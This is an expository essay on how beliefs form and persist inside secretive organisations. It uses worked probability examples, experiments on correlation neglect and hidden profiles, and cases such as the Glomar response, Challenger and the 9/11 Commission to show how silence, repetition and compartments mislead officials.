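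Suppose ten equally well-informed officials each have an estimate of what a project will cost. One of them runs the minister's office and talks to all the others, who talk only to her. After one round, she can average all ten estimates, and the other nine should adopt her figure because it is the best available. If each of them instead averages it with his own estimate, which it already includes, and everyone continues in this way, the group eventually agrees on a figure that gives her original estimate 36% of the weight and each of the others 7%, although all ten deserved 10%. The officials also become more confident with each round, because they think they are hearing something new.

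Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025) found that neither fully rational learning nor repeated averaging could match what their participants did on several kinds of network. Participants reacted too little to new information and did not imitate better-informed neighbours enough. But groups still did better when the people at the centre received no private signals, and networks built around a few central people did poorly even when the signals were accurate.

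Outside the laboratory, some people seem to avoid double counting by remembering where a story came from. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave noisy clues to members of a real social network and tracked how the clues spread through conversation. They tested whether people who received a clue by more than one path counted each arrival separately, or mentally tagged the clue with its source and counted it once. Tagging fitted the data better, once they allowed for the fact that clues rarely travelled more than two steps. Tagging works only if people can say who told them, which an official protecting an informant may not be free to do.

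### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it without a social setting, so participants did not have to guess how other people think. Participants estimated an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates directly. Others saw A's estimate and three messages giving the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The experimenters explained exactly how the messages were made.

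Suppose that A's estimate is 40 and the other three are 20. The best estimate is the average of the four, 25. A participant who received the messages would see 40, 30, 30 and 30. She could recover B's estimate by doubling 30 and subtracting 40, do the same for C and D, and arrive at 25. If she just averaged the four messages, she would get 32.5, because A's estimate is part of each one and would have five eighths of the weight.

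Many participants treated overlapping messages as if they were independent, while others avoided this mistake almost completely. Most had the arithmetic skills to get the answer right, but had trouble noticing the overlap and working out how to correct for it. Their beliefs improved considerably when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying independent estimates, and simplifying the problem also helped. This suggests that the error comes from how people approach a problem, and that asking them to trace each message back to its source can reduce it.

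*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), a theoretical paper, connects this mistake to a more general failure to think contingently, that is, to work through hypothetical cases such as "If the first report were false, would I still be hearing the second one?" It proves that, in its model, people who never reason this way treat any two unknown things as independent, except for any connection that appears in the information they already have. An official who never asks that question counts the second report as separate evidence.

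### One claim by several routes

Circular reporting occurs when one claim reaches people by several routes and they take it for several independent sources. The repetition is harmless if they know the reports share a source. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic illustration, a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that the news is true. In an office, the copies of a claim look different because different people have passed each one on and changed its wording.

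The budget officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the secret project exists. A contractor then tells the engineer that he once saw its hangar. Suppose his story has a likelihood ratio of 3. The engineer repeats the story to the budget officer. The contractor has also told a friend in the foreign ministry, who mentions it in a memorandum that reaches her. A journalist hears it from the friend and writes that "officials" have described a hangar. Finally, a retired general reads the article and mentions it to her over lunch.

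She began with odds of 1 to 9. One report with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. This is the right answer however many times she hears the story, provided the people who pass it on know nothing more about it. If she mistakes the four versions for four independent reports, she multiplies the odds by 3 four times and gets 81 to 9, a probability of 90%.

| Routes by which she hears the one report | Odds if she counts each route as a source | Her belief | Correct belief |
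|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% | 25% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | 96% | 25% |
| 6 | 729 to 9 | 99% | 25% |

If she treated many such stories this way, she would be 90% sure of each, but three quarters of them would be false.

Repetition adds evidence if the people who pass a story on check it first. Suppose that each of the three later carriers knows a little about such projects and would drop an obvious mistake, so that each is a fifth more likely to repeat the story if it is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio becomes 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 5.2, and her belief should rise to 37%. She would have to think very highly of the carriers' judgement to justify 90%.

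The story can also go back to the person who started it. If the contractor reads the article, he may take it as confirmation of what he thought he saw and tell the story with more conviction, which gives his listeners a reason to raise the likelihood ratio. Something like this probably happened to the American writer Alex Haley. While tracing the family history that became *Roots* (1976), he told Gambian experts about an ancestor called Kunta Kinte. A man in the Gambian village of Juffure later told him a very similar story, which Haley took as confirmation. Critics concluded that the man was repeating what Haley had told the experts. Intelligence officials have applied the term to reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and the Pentagon office that investigates UFO reports has used it to explain much of the belief in recovered alien craft.

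A cascade and a circular report can look the same from outside, since in both a large group agrees on very little evidence. They differ in how sure the members are and in what it takes to change their minds. The officials in the radar cascade remain unsure, and one weak public test is enough to break it. An official who has counted the hangar story ten times puts the odds that the project exists at more than 6,500 to 1. If she then saw a document a thousand times more likely to exist if there were no project, she would still be 87% sure that there was one. If she had counted the contractor's story only once, the same document would leave her thinking the chance that the project exists was about one in 3,000.

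## Reading silence, clearances and secrecy as evidence

In a secret organisation, much of what officials learn from their colleagues comes from observing them. They notice who has a pass for the locked floor, who stops talking when they come in, which team has money to spend and which projects have code names. Any of these can support a rumour, but usually only weakly, because people in an organisation full of real secrets would often notice the same things if the rumour were false.

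### What a refusal to comment is worth

Suppose an official thinks a rumour about a secret project has a 20% chance of being true. She asks a colleague who would know, and he refuses to comment. If the ministry requires staff to refuse comment on all rumours, true or false, he would have given the same answer either way. His refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should still put the chance at 20%.

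Now suppose she thinks that staff never comment on true rumours but deny false ones half the time. A refusal to comment is then twice as probable if the rumour is true, so the odds become 2 to 4 and her belief rises to 33%. If two more colleagues refuse and she treats all three refusals as independent, the odds double twice more, to 8 to 4, and her belief reaches 67%.

Whether 67% is correct depends on why she expected a denial half the time. It is correct if each colleague independently has a 50% chance of denying a false rumour. But perhaps she doesn't know the ministry's rule, and gives even chances to "refuse every question" and "deny whatever is false". The first refusal still has a likelihood ratio of 2, but she learns nothing by asking more people. If the rumour is false and one colleague has refused, the rule must be to refuse every question, so everyone else will refuse too.

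| Refusals she has heard | Everyone must always refuse | Everyone follows one rule, but she doesn't know which | Each colleague decides separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 89% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% | over 99% |

Colleagues in one ministry usually follow the same rule, so counting each refusal as separate evidence is a form of correlation neglect. She could find out which rule applies by asking about a project she has just invented. If her colleagues refuse to comment on that too, her belief in the original rumour should return to 20%.

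### The Glomar response

American agencies have a formal policy of this kind, called the "Glomar response" after a ship. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the CIA decided to raise it secretly. The billionaire Howard Hughes provided the cover story by announcing that his company would build a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor. The ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, began the salvage in June 1974. The story reached the newspapers in February 1975, after burglars stole Hughes's private files. When a journalist requested records, the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that any existed. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that helps people with such requests, traces the policy's name to this case, although a railway company had used the words "neither confirm nor deny" with reporters as early as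 1911.

A policy of refusing to confirm or deny that records exist protects secrets only if agencies also use it when they have nothing to hide. The Department of Justice cites a 2012 case in which the CIA told a court that if the agency gave this response only after finding classified records, people would take the response as an admission.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, gave an example in a later case. If it told requesters that it had no intelligence on Persons A and B but refused to answer about Person C, everyone would conclude that C had come to its attention, and adversaries would learn that A and B could communicate safely. Judge Millett (2025), in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, accepted the agencies' reasons and confirmed that they need not search their files before refusing. If an agency has not searched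 its files, its answer cannot depend on what they contain, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A requester can still learn something from such a refusal. The CIA lists ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny that it has records, including covert relationships and its budget, so a requester who receives this answer has probably asked about one of them. Officials also reveal information by mistake. According to MuckRock, a site that helps people request government records, the FBI refused to confirm or deny that it had records on illegal online markets, but justified the refusal with an exemption for ongoing proceedings, which implied that there were proceedings.

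People easily read too much into an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it has a record. In an article published by the Cato Institute, a requester investigating FBI surveillance called the refusals he had received extremely concerning. But agencies also respond this way to requests for routine records. The Freedom of the Press Foundation found that the Centers for Disease Control had neither confirmed nor denied having a list of high-security biological laboratories.

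The Department of Justice once told the public that agencies could give a Glomar response "only under very rare circumstances". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses* counted more than 5,000 in the five fiscal years from 2017 to 2021, over half of them from the NSA. The count has no figures from the CIA or the FBI, so the true total is higher. Outside the NSA, 79% of the refusals cited an exemption for law enforcement records and 66% cited personal privacy, so most of them probably concerned a person's personal or investigative file rather than a secret project.

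Courts require an agency to admit that records exist only if the government has officially acknowledged them. Leaks, press reports and widespread speculation do not count, so an agency can keep refusing to comment on something that everybody believes. Its continued refusal is not evidence that the belief is true.

### Silence among colleagues

The engineer who changes the subject is not following a written policy about rumours, so his silence could be more informative than an agency's. But people with clearances have strong reasons to keep quiet about anything that might be secret. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, said in remarks held by the National Security Archive that such people fear losing their jobs, careers and clearances, and that being trusted with secrets becomes part of their identity. These reasons apply almost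 equally whether a colleague knows the rumour is true, knows it is false or has no idea.

People sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from silence, reasoning that if the project were real, somebody would have talked by now. Ellsberg thought this was usually wrong. In a passage from his memoir, reprinted in Daily Kos' *The Cult of Secrecy in Government and the Undermining of Democracy*, he maintains that the great majority of secrets never reach the public, even when thousands of insiders know them. Suppose someone thinks a project is 20% likely to be real. If a real project had only a 10% chance of leaking, the absence of a leak would lower that belief to 18%. If the chance were 90%, it would lower the belief to 2%. Ellsberg had unusually good grounds for his view, but the chance that any one project would leak is a guess.

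### Money, code names and passes

Spending seems harder to fake than a lowered voice, since somebody had to approve it. But it is better evidence that something is going on than of what that is. The *Glomar Explorer* was a costly, one-of-a-kind ship that anyone could see, yet the Soviet Union did not work out what it was for until the press reported it. The blank line in the ministry's budget is weaker evidence still. Suppose the ministry has so many secret programmes that the engineer would have a 95% chance of seeing such a line without the rumoured project, and would be certain to see one with it. Seeing the line would then raise a 20% belief in the project to only 21%. The people who approved the money may also have relied on colleagues who seemed to know, in which case the spending is a result of the belief and gives no further reason to hold it.

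A code name shows that somebody once needed a name for something, which might be an exercise, a cancelled study or a plan that nobody carried out. A pass for a locked floor shows that its holder may enter but reveals very little about what is inside. In at least one secret American programme, superiors even showed new officers details of a programme that did not exist.

These signs tend to occur together because any large ministry with real secrets has all of them. If the budget officer gave a silence, a blank budget line, a code name and a colleague's pass a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each and multiplied the ratios, her belief would rise from 20% to 56%. Most of that rise is a mistake, since she would see all four in her ministry even if this project did not exist.

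### Why secrets seem more valuable than they are

The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906) that people overrate secrets because they reverse a sound observation. They see that people often keep valuable things from others, and assume that whatever others keep from them must be valuable. Simmel called it a typical but illogical mistake to think that "everything secret is something essential and significant".

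Suppose that 5% of a ministry's documents are important, and that officials classify 90% of the important ones and 30% of the rest. Classification is then evidence of importance, with a likelihood ratio of 3, but only 14% of the classified documents are important. Somebody who knew only that nearly all important documents are classified might reverse the relationship and expect the figure to be close to 90%.

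Simmel also noticed that a secret gives its holder status whatever it contains. Children boast that they know something other children don't, and sometimes there is no secret at all. Bergman (2026), in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!*, studied adults doing something similar in a Swedish online forum. Over sixteen and a half years, 502 people wrote 7,644 posts about a supposed secret bunker for the wartime government, and twenty of them wrote almost half. Participants hinted at what they knew, mentioned private messages and referred vaguely to past jobs. Anyone who revealed everything would have lost the status that came from knowing it, so the discussion had no natural end.

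Bergman thinks it unlikely that all these people had the knowledge they implied, because their hints suggested different things. He chose not to check which claims were true, and he classified the posts alone, so we cannot tell from the study how many of the hints were empty. Forum users also risk less by hinting than officials do. But an ignorant person risks no more by hinting than a knowledgeable one, and perhaps less, because the ignorant person has no secret to give away.

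### The secrecy heuristic

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by University of Colorado psychologists Travers, Van Boven and Judd, tested a version of Simmel's idea. The heuristic is the rule of thumb that secret information must be good information. Van Boven and Judd describe two of the three experiments in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, an article in The New York Times.

In one experiment, participants read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the supposedly classified paper was more accurate and better reasoned. In the other experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memorandum about selling jets to Taiwan. Participants who believed it had once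 been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate, and thought the officials who had relied on it had acted more wisely.

*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) describes an experiment in which people gave secret information more weight when they judged hypothetical foreign policies. The effects were modest. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of secret information at 7.46 on average and public information at 6.93. A difference of about half a point would not persuade many people of something absurd, but it could settle a close question, and an official who reads secret papers all day may make the same small error hundreds of times.

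The participants may have been reasonable. They did not know that the researchers had assigned the labels at random, and secret information is sometimes better. For instance, a tip about a share price is valuable only while few people have it. The experiments show that people give secret documents extra credit, but cannot show how much extra credit such documents deserve in general.

Later research on related questions is mixed. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that when anonymous officials hint at secret military action, people infer that the policy is working and support it more. However, respondents in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* generally disliked their government negotiating in secret, though they minded less if the talks involved sensitive information. People may well distrust a government's reasons for secrecy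 and still think its secret files are more accurate than the newspapers.

Some professionals know not to rely on a report's classification marking as a sign of its quality. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015), a post by a trained military intelligence officer who had held a clearance since 1991, advises readers to judge a report instead by who produced it and how.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

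The post quotes a conversation from late 1968, when Henry Kissinger was about to enter government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances above Top Secret. Ellsberg told him he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the hidden information. After about two weeks he would forget he had ever lacked it and think everybody else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that the information was often inaccurate and could mislead him as badly as a newspaper could. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the same passage from Ellsberg's memoir.

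In the meantime he would find it hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. He would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this question is so tiring that people eventually give up and stop listening, and that he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

The question is sensible, but people go wrong when they stop trying to answer it. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a foreign army is about to attack, and a secret report with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises her belief to 90%. A historian who knows the country well, but has not seen the report, tells her that an attack is unlikely. His reasons are independent of the report, and evidence like his is six times as likely if no attack is coming. She thinks he would change his mind if he read the report. He would, but only to odds of 9 to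 6, or 60%. She should also move to 60%, but if she ignores him she stays at 90%.

She could avoid the mistake without revealing anything by asking for his reasons instead of his conclusion, then checking whether the report answers them. Otherwise, evidence from outside never reaches the people with access, while people outside keep assuming that those with access have taken everything into account.

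This account is Ellsberg's testimony alone, published more than thirty years after the conversation. *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review of the memoir in The Nation, cautions that his understanding of his relations with other people is open to question. His description of the habit is more credible because he admits to having had it.

### When deference is right

People with access to secret information are often right, and refusing to defer to them can lead to worse mistakes than deferring. *Intelligence and War* (Rovner, 2022) recounts that before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British agencies warned bluntly about Russian intentions and released details of suspected plans to manufacture a pretext. Several European governments doubted that Russia would invade. The agencies had seen evidence that most of their audience had not, and if they had been wrong, events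 would have shown it within weeks.

Secrecy can also make advice more honest. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, argues that advisers are more willing to tell powerful people unwelcome things in private. If so, a secret assessment may deserve more trust than a public one by the same author.

Deferring to someone therefore makes sense only if they have seen evidence and would be likely to speak or act differently if the claim were false. Suppose that a colleague with access talks about the rumoured project as if it were real. If she has seen the evidence, she would do this 95% of the time if the project exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If she has seen nothing and is going by what others seem to think, she would do it 80% of the time in either case. A listener who starts at 20% should move to about 83% if she has seen the evidence and stay at 20% if she hasn't.

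| Chance that she has seen the evidence | Likelihood ratio of her manner | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 83% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 65% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 34% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

Even a 10% chance that she is only repeating others cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. At 50%, her confident manner is about as strong evidence as the single refusal to comment that raised the belief to 33%.

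The second condition matters as much. Suppose the colleague has certainly seen the evidence, but when it shows there is no project, she still plays along half the time because correcting people would reveal what she has access to. The likelihood ratio of her manner then falls from 19 to 1.9, and the listener should be only 32% confident that the project exists.

The budget officer can get some idea of whether the engineer would contradict a false rumour by noticing whether he ever contradicts any. To learn whether he has seen evidence about the project, she would have to ask him, and the need-to-know rule gives him a good reason not to answer.

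## How compartments stop people from comparing notes

In theory, the budget officer and the engineer could settle their question without showing each other any documents. Each would say how probable the secret project seemed, listen to the other's figure, revise, and state a new one. Economists have worked out the conditions under which such an exchange succeeds, and secrecy rules remove one of them.

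### Agreement by exchanging opinions

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before receiving any private evidence. The two people may have seen different evidence since then, and neither needs to know what the other saw. Each person knowing the other's probability is not enough. The proof also assumes that both people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, that whatever they have learned is true, and that all of this is common knowledge.

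To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth, from the radar example, puts the chance that the radar works at 70%. What she and Omar know in common leaves a set of situations possible. Ruth's private evidence divides that set into groups, and she knows which group contains the real situation. She must give 70% in every group, because if she would have said 60% in one of them, her 70% would not be common knowledge. The probability for the whole set is an average of the groups' figures, so it is also 70%. If Omar's figure is common knowledge too, it must equal the probability for the same set by the same reasoning, so it is 70% as well.

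*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two people can reach agreement by talking. They take turns stating a probability, and each revises theirs after hearing the other's. If each could have learned only finitely many different things, they stop revising after a finite number of turns, and by then they agree.

Suppose Ruth and Omar start at even odds on whether another radar works, and each has seen one independent test that the other hasn't. Ruth's result is four times as probable if the radar works as if it doesn't, so she says 80%. Omar knows that she started from even odds, so he can work out her likelihood ratio of 4. His own result is nine times as probable if the radar doesn't work, so he combines the two to get odds of 4 to 9 and says 31%. Ruth divides his odds by her own ratio of 4 to find his ratio of 1/9, and moves to 31% too. After two statements,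 both have taken account of both tests without seeing each other's reports.

Sharing opinions does not always reveal all the evidence behind them. Suppose two officials each hold a file number, and a project exists exactly when both numbers are odd or both are even. If odd and even numbers are equally common, each official puts the chance that the project exists at 50%. They learn nothing from hearing each other's estimate, although they would know the answer for certain if they compared files. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and the example suggests why. If odd numbers were even slightly more common, an official holding one would say 51% and an official holding an even one would say 49%, so each could tell which kind of number the other held. They would have to give exact figures, though, because they would again learn nothing if both said "about 50%".

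Agreement can also take a long time. For any number of turns, there is an example in which two people repeat the same conflicting opinions for that long and then suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, went further and proved that almost any finite conversation could be the start of a rational one. The only exception is a conversation in which one person claims absolute certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, the first four statements are all 25%, and then both speakers move to 75%. Most of those four statements rule something out, even though the number stays the same, because a speaker with certain kinds of evidence would have said 0% or 100% instead. The diners with sauce on their faces learn from each other's inaction in much the same way.

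Secrecy rules stop people's opinions from being common knowledge, though they leave their priors unchanged. If an official with access told the budget officer "I put it at zero", he would be disclosing what his access had shown him. An official without access has no reason to raise the subject under need-to-know rules. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest treating silence as a repetition of the speaker's last opinion. This makes sense if the speaker is free to say that she has changed her mind, but the engineer is not, so nobody can read his silence that way.

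### A hundred empty compartments

A hypothetical ministry has 100 compartments with one official in each. All the officials initially think that a rumoured programme is 50% likely to exist and that, if it does, it is equally likely to be in any compartment. One official searches her own compartment and finds nothing. She had a 99% chance of finding nothing if the programme exists and a 100% chance if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99. The odds that the programme exists therefore fall from 100:100 to 99:100, and her belief falls from 50% to 49.7%.

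She is right to move so little. She should now be slightly more confident that the programme is in somebody else's compartment, at 49.7% rather than 49.5%. An official who had started at 90% would end at 89.9%, and would probably say that the programme must be in someone else's compartment. If the programme does not exist, all 100 officials can reason like this without making a mistake and still wrongly place it in someone else's compartment. Some Iraqi commanders thought this way in 2003 about chemical weapons that their own units did not have.

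If several officials tell each other what they found, the odds fall in proportion to the share of compartments still unsearched:

| Officials who pool what they found | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 47% | 89% |
| 50 | 33% | 82% |
| 90 | 9% | 47% |
| 99 | 1% | 8% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

Small groups of colleagues therefore gain little from comparing notes. Ten officials who trusted each other completely and broke the rules to do so would remain almost as convinced as before. An investigator who averaged the opinions of all 100 officials would do no better, since the average is 49.7%. She would have to ask what each official had found instead.

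It would also work for the officials to state in turn how likely they think it is that the programme exists. The first official says 49.7%. He would have said 100% if he had found the programme, so the second official learns that his compartment is empty. Hers is empty too, so she says 49.5%. The estimates keep falling until the hundredth official says zero.

Comparing notes works only if an official who had the programme would answer differently from one who didn't, and the rules tell him not to. Suppose he would admit it half the time. If an official with an empty compartment asked the other 99 and nobody admitted having the programme, her belief that it exists should fall to 33%, about the same as if she had pooled findings with 49 completely honest colleagues. If he would never admit it, she could ask everybody and her belief would still be 49.7%.

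Officials can also keep believing in a programme after every listed compartment has been searched if they suspect the list is incomplete, which is reasonable in a country that keeps the existence of some programmes secret. Suppose an official thinks a real programme would have a one in ten chance of being in an unlisted compartment. If she initially thought the programme was 50% likely to exist, she should lower that to 9% after hearing that all 100 listed compartments are empty. If she started at 90%, she should still be at 47%.

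Real systems have been larger than this one. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, which reviewed American security practices, counted more than 300 compartments for intelligence alone, down from over 800 not long before. A central authority for each control system decided who had a need-to-know. With 800 compartments, someone who finds their own empty lowers a 50% belief only to 49.97%.

### What people mention when they are free to talk

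Officials would not pool everything they knew even if they were free to talk. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students met in groups of four to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. All three candidates had four facts against them, but A had eight in his favour, while B and C had four each.

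Of the 18 groups in which every member read all the facts, 83% chose candidate A. In other groups, the researchers split the facts among the members. In one version, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. The four members together still had every fact, and the instructions had warned them that their information might differ. Yet only 18% of the 38 groups with split information chose A. In the version that favoured B, discussion increased the share of members who preferred him from 61% to 75%.

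Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the split groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had read those points at the start. All seven split groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the beginning.

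In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose an inferior option most of the time, even though members had financial incentives to find the best one and wanted the same things from it. Laboratory groups may not try very hard, because they are strangers with a few minutes to spend on a question that does not affect them, but this result suggests that low effort is not the whole explanation. Groups do better in some versions of the task. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) gave groups of three to six people up to 15 minutes to choose a new member of a university's faculty, and 23 of 44 groups found the right candidate. These participants knew that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, which is more guidance than most committees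 get.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012. Sharika and colleagues report the result that groups with split information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full set. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) gives the correlations with decision quality. The share of the unique facts that a group mentioned had a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in quality. The share of the discussion spent on unique facts had a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6%. Mentioning each unique fact once seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

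The same review found that groups did no better when they were larger or had to answer to an outside audience, but they did improve when members knew who held which information. Compartments conceal who holds what, since the names on an access list are often secret.

Hearing other people's conclusions early makes a hidden profile harder to solve. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, gave some participants invented information about which option the other members preferred. Of the participants who heard nothing about preferences, 61% solved the problem, compared with 28% of those given the invented information. The second group paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards, and did worse even when one of the supposed preferences was for the right answer. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded if they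 exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they began with preferences. In an organisation that circulates conclusions without the evidence behind them, everybody begins with preferences and many people never get to the facts.

### Secrecy that nobody intends

An organisation can develop something like compartments even when no rule forbids people from talking. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned the night before that cold could damage the rubber O-ring seals and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who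 made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' written advice.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a mistake and that nobody had committed misconduct. Actions she had first taken for violations turned out to be consistent with NASA's rules, according to her remarks quoted in Times Higher Education. Over several years, engineers and managers had together come to treat damage to the seals as acceptable, because each damaged shuttle came back safely.

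Vaughan used "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps information from people who need it. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. Psych Safety, a website about how people speak up at work, lists its elements as the division of labour, information held in segments, and barriers between work groups and up the hierarchy. A specialist knows one component well, a manager oversees twenty components and reads a summary of each, and a senior manager reads a summary of those summaries. Even when everyone does the job properly, a doubt that took an engineer ten pages to explain may be shortened to "acceptable risk" on the way up.

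Missing information only partly explains the decision, since the managers who overruled the engineers had heard the warning directly. But because of structural secrecy, abolishing compartments would not by itself let anyone see all the evidence. Formal compartments add a legal barrier. An engineer at Morton Thiokol could in principle have telephoned a senior NASA official, at some risk to his career, but an official who did the same with a secret from a compartment would be breaking the law.

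### What two American commissions found

The Moynihan Commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Representative Larry Combest, reported on secrecy across the American government in 1997. Its report, *Secrecy*, treats secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. Among the harms it lists is that policymakers are not fully informed. This matters more here than the public's lack of knowledge, because it means that the people for whom the government collects secrets do not always get them.

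Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reported that the Moynihan Commission also thought secrets would be safer if there were fewer of them, and that a secret was "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". Leaks had become almost routine, so neither the public nor officials trusted the system. Removing information that no longer needed protection would leave more effort for protecting the rest. The commission did see progress, as agencies had already reduced the number of special access programmes and compartments.

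The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes how separate offices failed to combine what they knew about two of the future hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa. In March it learned that the other, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man went on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent working on a criminal case then wanted to join the search for Mihdhar, but an FBI analyst told him that the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators barred him from it. The commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules.

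The 9/11 Commission criticised need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also noted that officials risk punishment for sharing too much but almost nothing for sharing too little. The commission was studying a real threat that people failed to see, and it drew no conclusions about false beliefs. But an official who finds nothing in a compartment has the same incentives to stay quiet as one who finds half of a plot, and has less reason to think that anybody would want to hear about it.

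One of the commission's remedies could make false beliefs harder to detect. It recommended that agencies separate a report's content from the details of its source, and put the content first in a form that many people could read. This helps readers combine facts from different offices, but it also removes the details that would let a reader recognise a claim she has already heard. Under the proposal, readers could request those details, and each request would be recorded. The remedy therefore depends on how often readers ask and how often agencies agree.

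### Why secrecy makes a wrong belief last

In the radar example, one weak test broke a cascade of a thousand officials because the ministry published the result. If the ministry had kept the result in a compartment, only the people with access to that compartment would have changed their minds.

Other officials would at least have noticed somebody rejecting the radar, but they cannot see disbelief in a secret project in the same way. An official who learns that the project does not exist stops speculating about it and changes the subject when others bring it up. Believers take this as a sign that she has learned something, since a believer who thinks he has been let into the secret behaves the same way.

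Suppose 100 people work in an office and all believe in a project that does not exist. Each year, 5% of the remaining believers come across decisive evidence that it does not exist, but must keep this to themselves. Each year, 10% of the staff also leave, and their replacements pick up the belief from the people around them. The number of disbelievers rises, then levels off at about a third of the office, because they leave as fast as new ones appear. Over thirty years, more than a hundred people discover the truth, yet two thirds of the office still believe in the project. If the first person to find out had been able to tell everybody, and had been believed, the belief would have ended in the first year.

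Secrecy also makes it harder to detect the double counting that makes people confident in such beliefs. The budget officer who heard the contractor's story by four routes could have corrected her estimate from 90% back to 25% by asking each person where it came from. In a secret organisation the answer may be "a source with good access", and an agency that wants to hide who its informant is has reason to describe him differently in different reports, which makes one man look like two. His name would settle the matter, but it is the most closely guarded fact in the file.

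A cascade is no longer fragile once new evidence cannot reach everyone in it. The belief may then last as long as the organisation keeps hiring, however weak the evidence for it.

Secrecy can also stop a false belief from starting, because people who never hear a rumour cannot copy it. If conclusions were as hard to share as evidence, each compartment would have to judge for itself. False beliefs last when hints, code names and confident manners pass between compartments but documents do not. This is common because hints and manners are hard to police.

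### The case for compartments

Organisations use compartments mainly because each additional person who knows a secret might give it away. If everyone with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each year, a secret that 20 people know has about a 10% chance of getting out that year, and one that 1,000 people know is almost certain to. Leaks can get people killed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, betrayed Soviet citizens who were spying for the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed several of them. People would be less willing to become informants if they expected thousands of officials to read their names.

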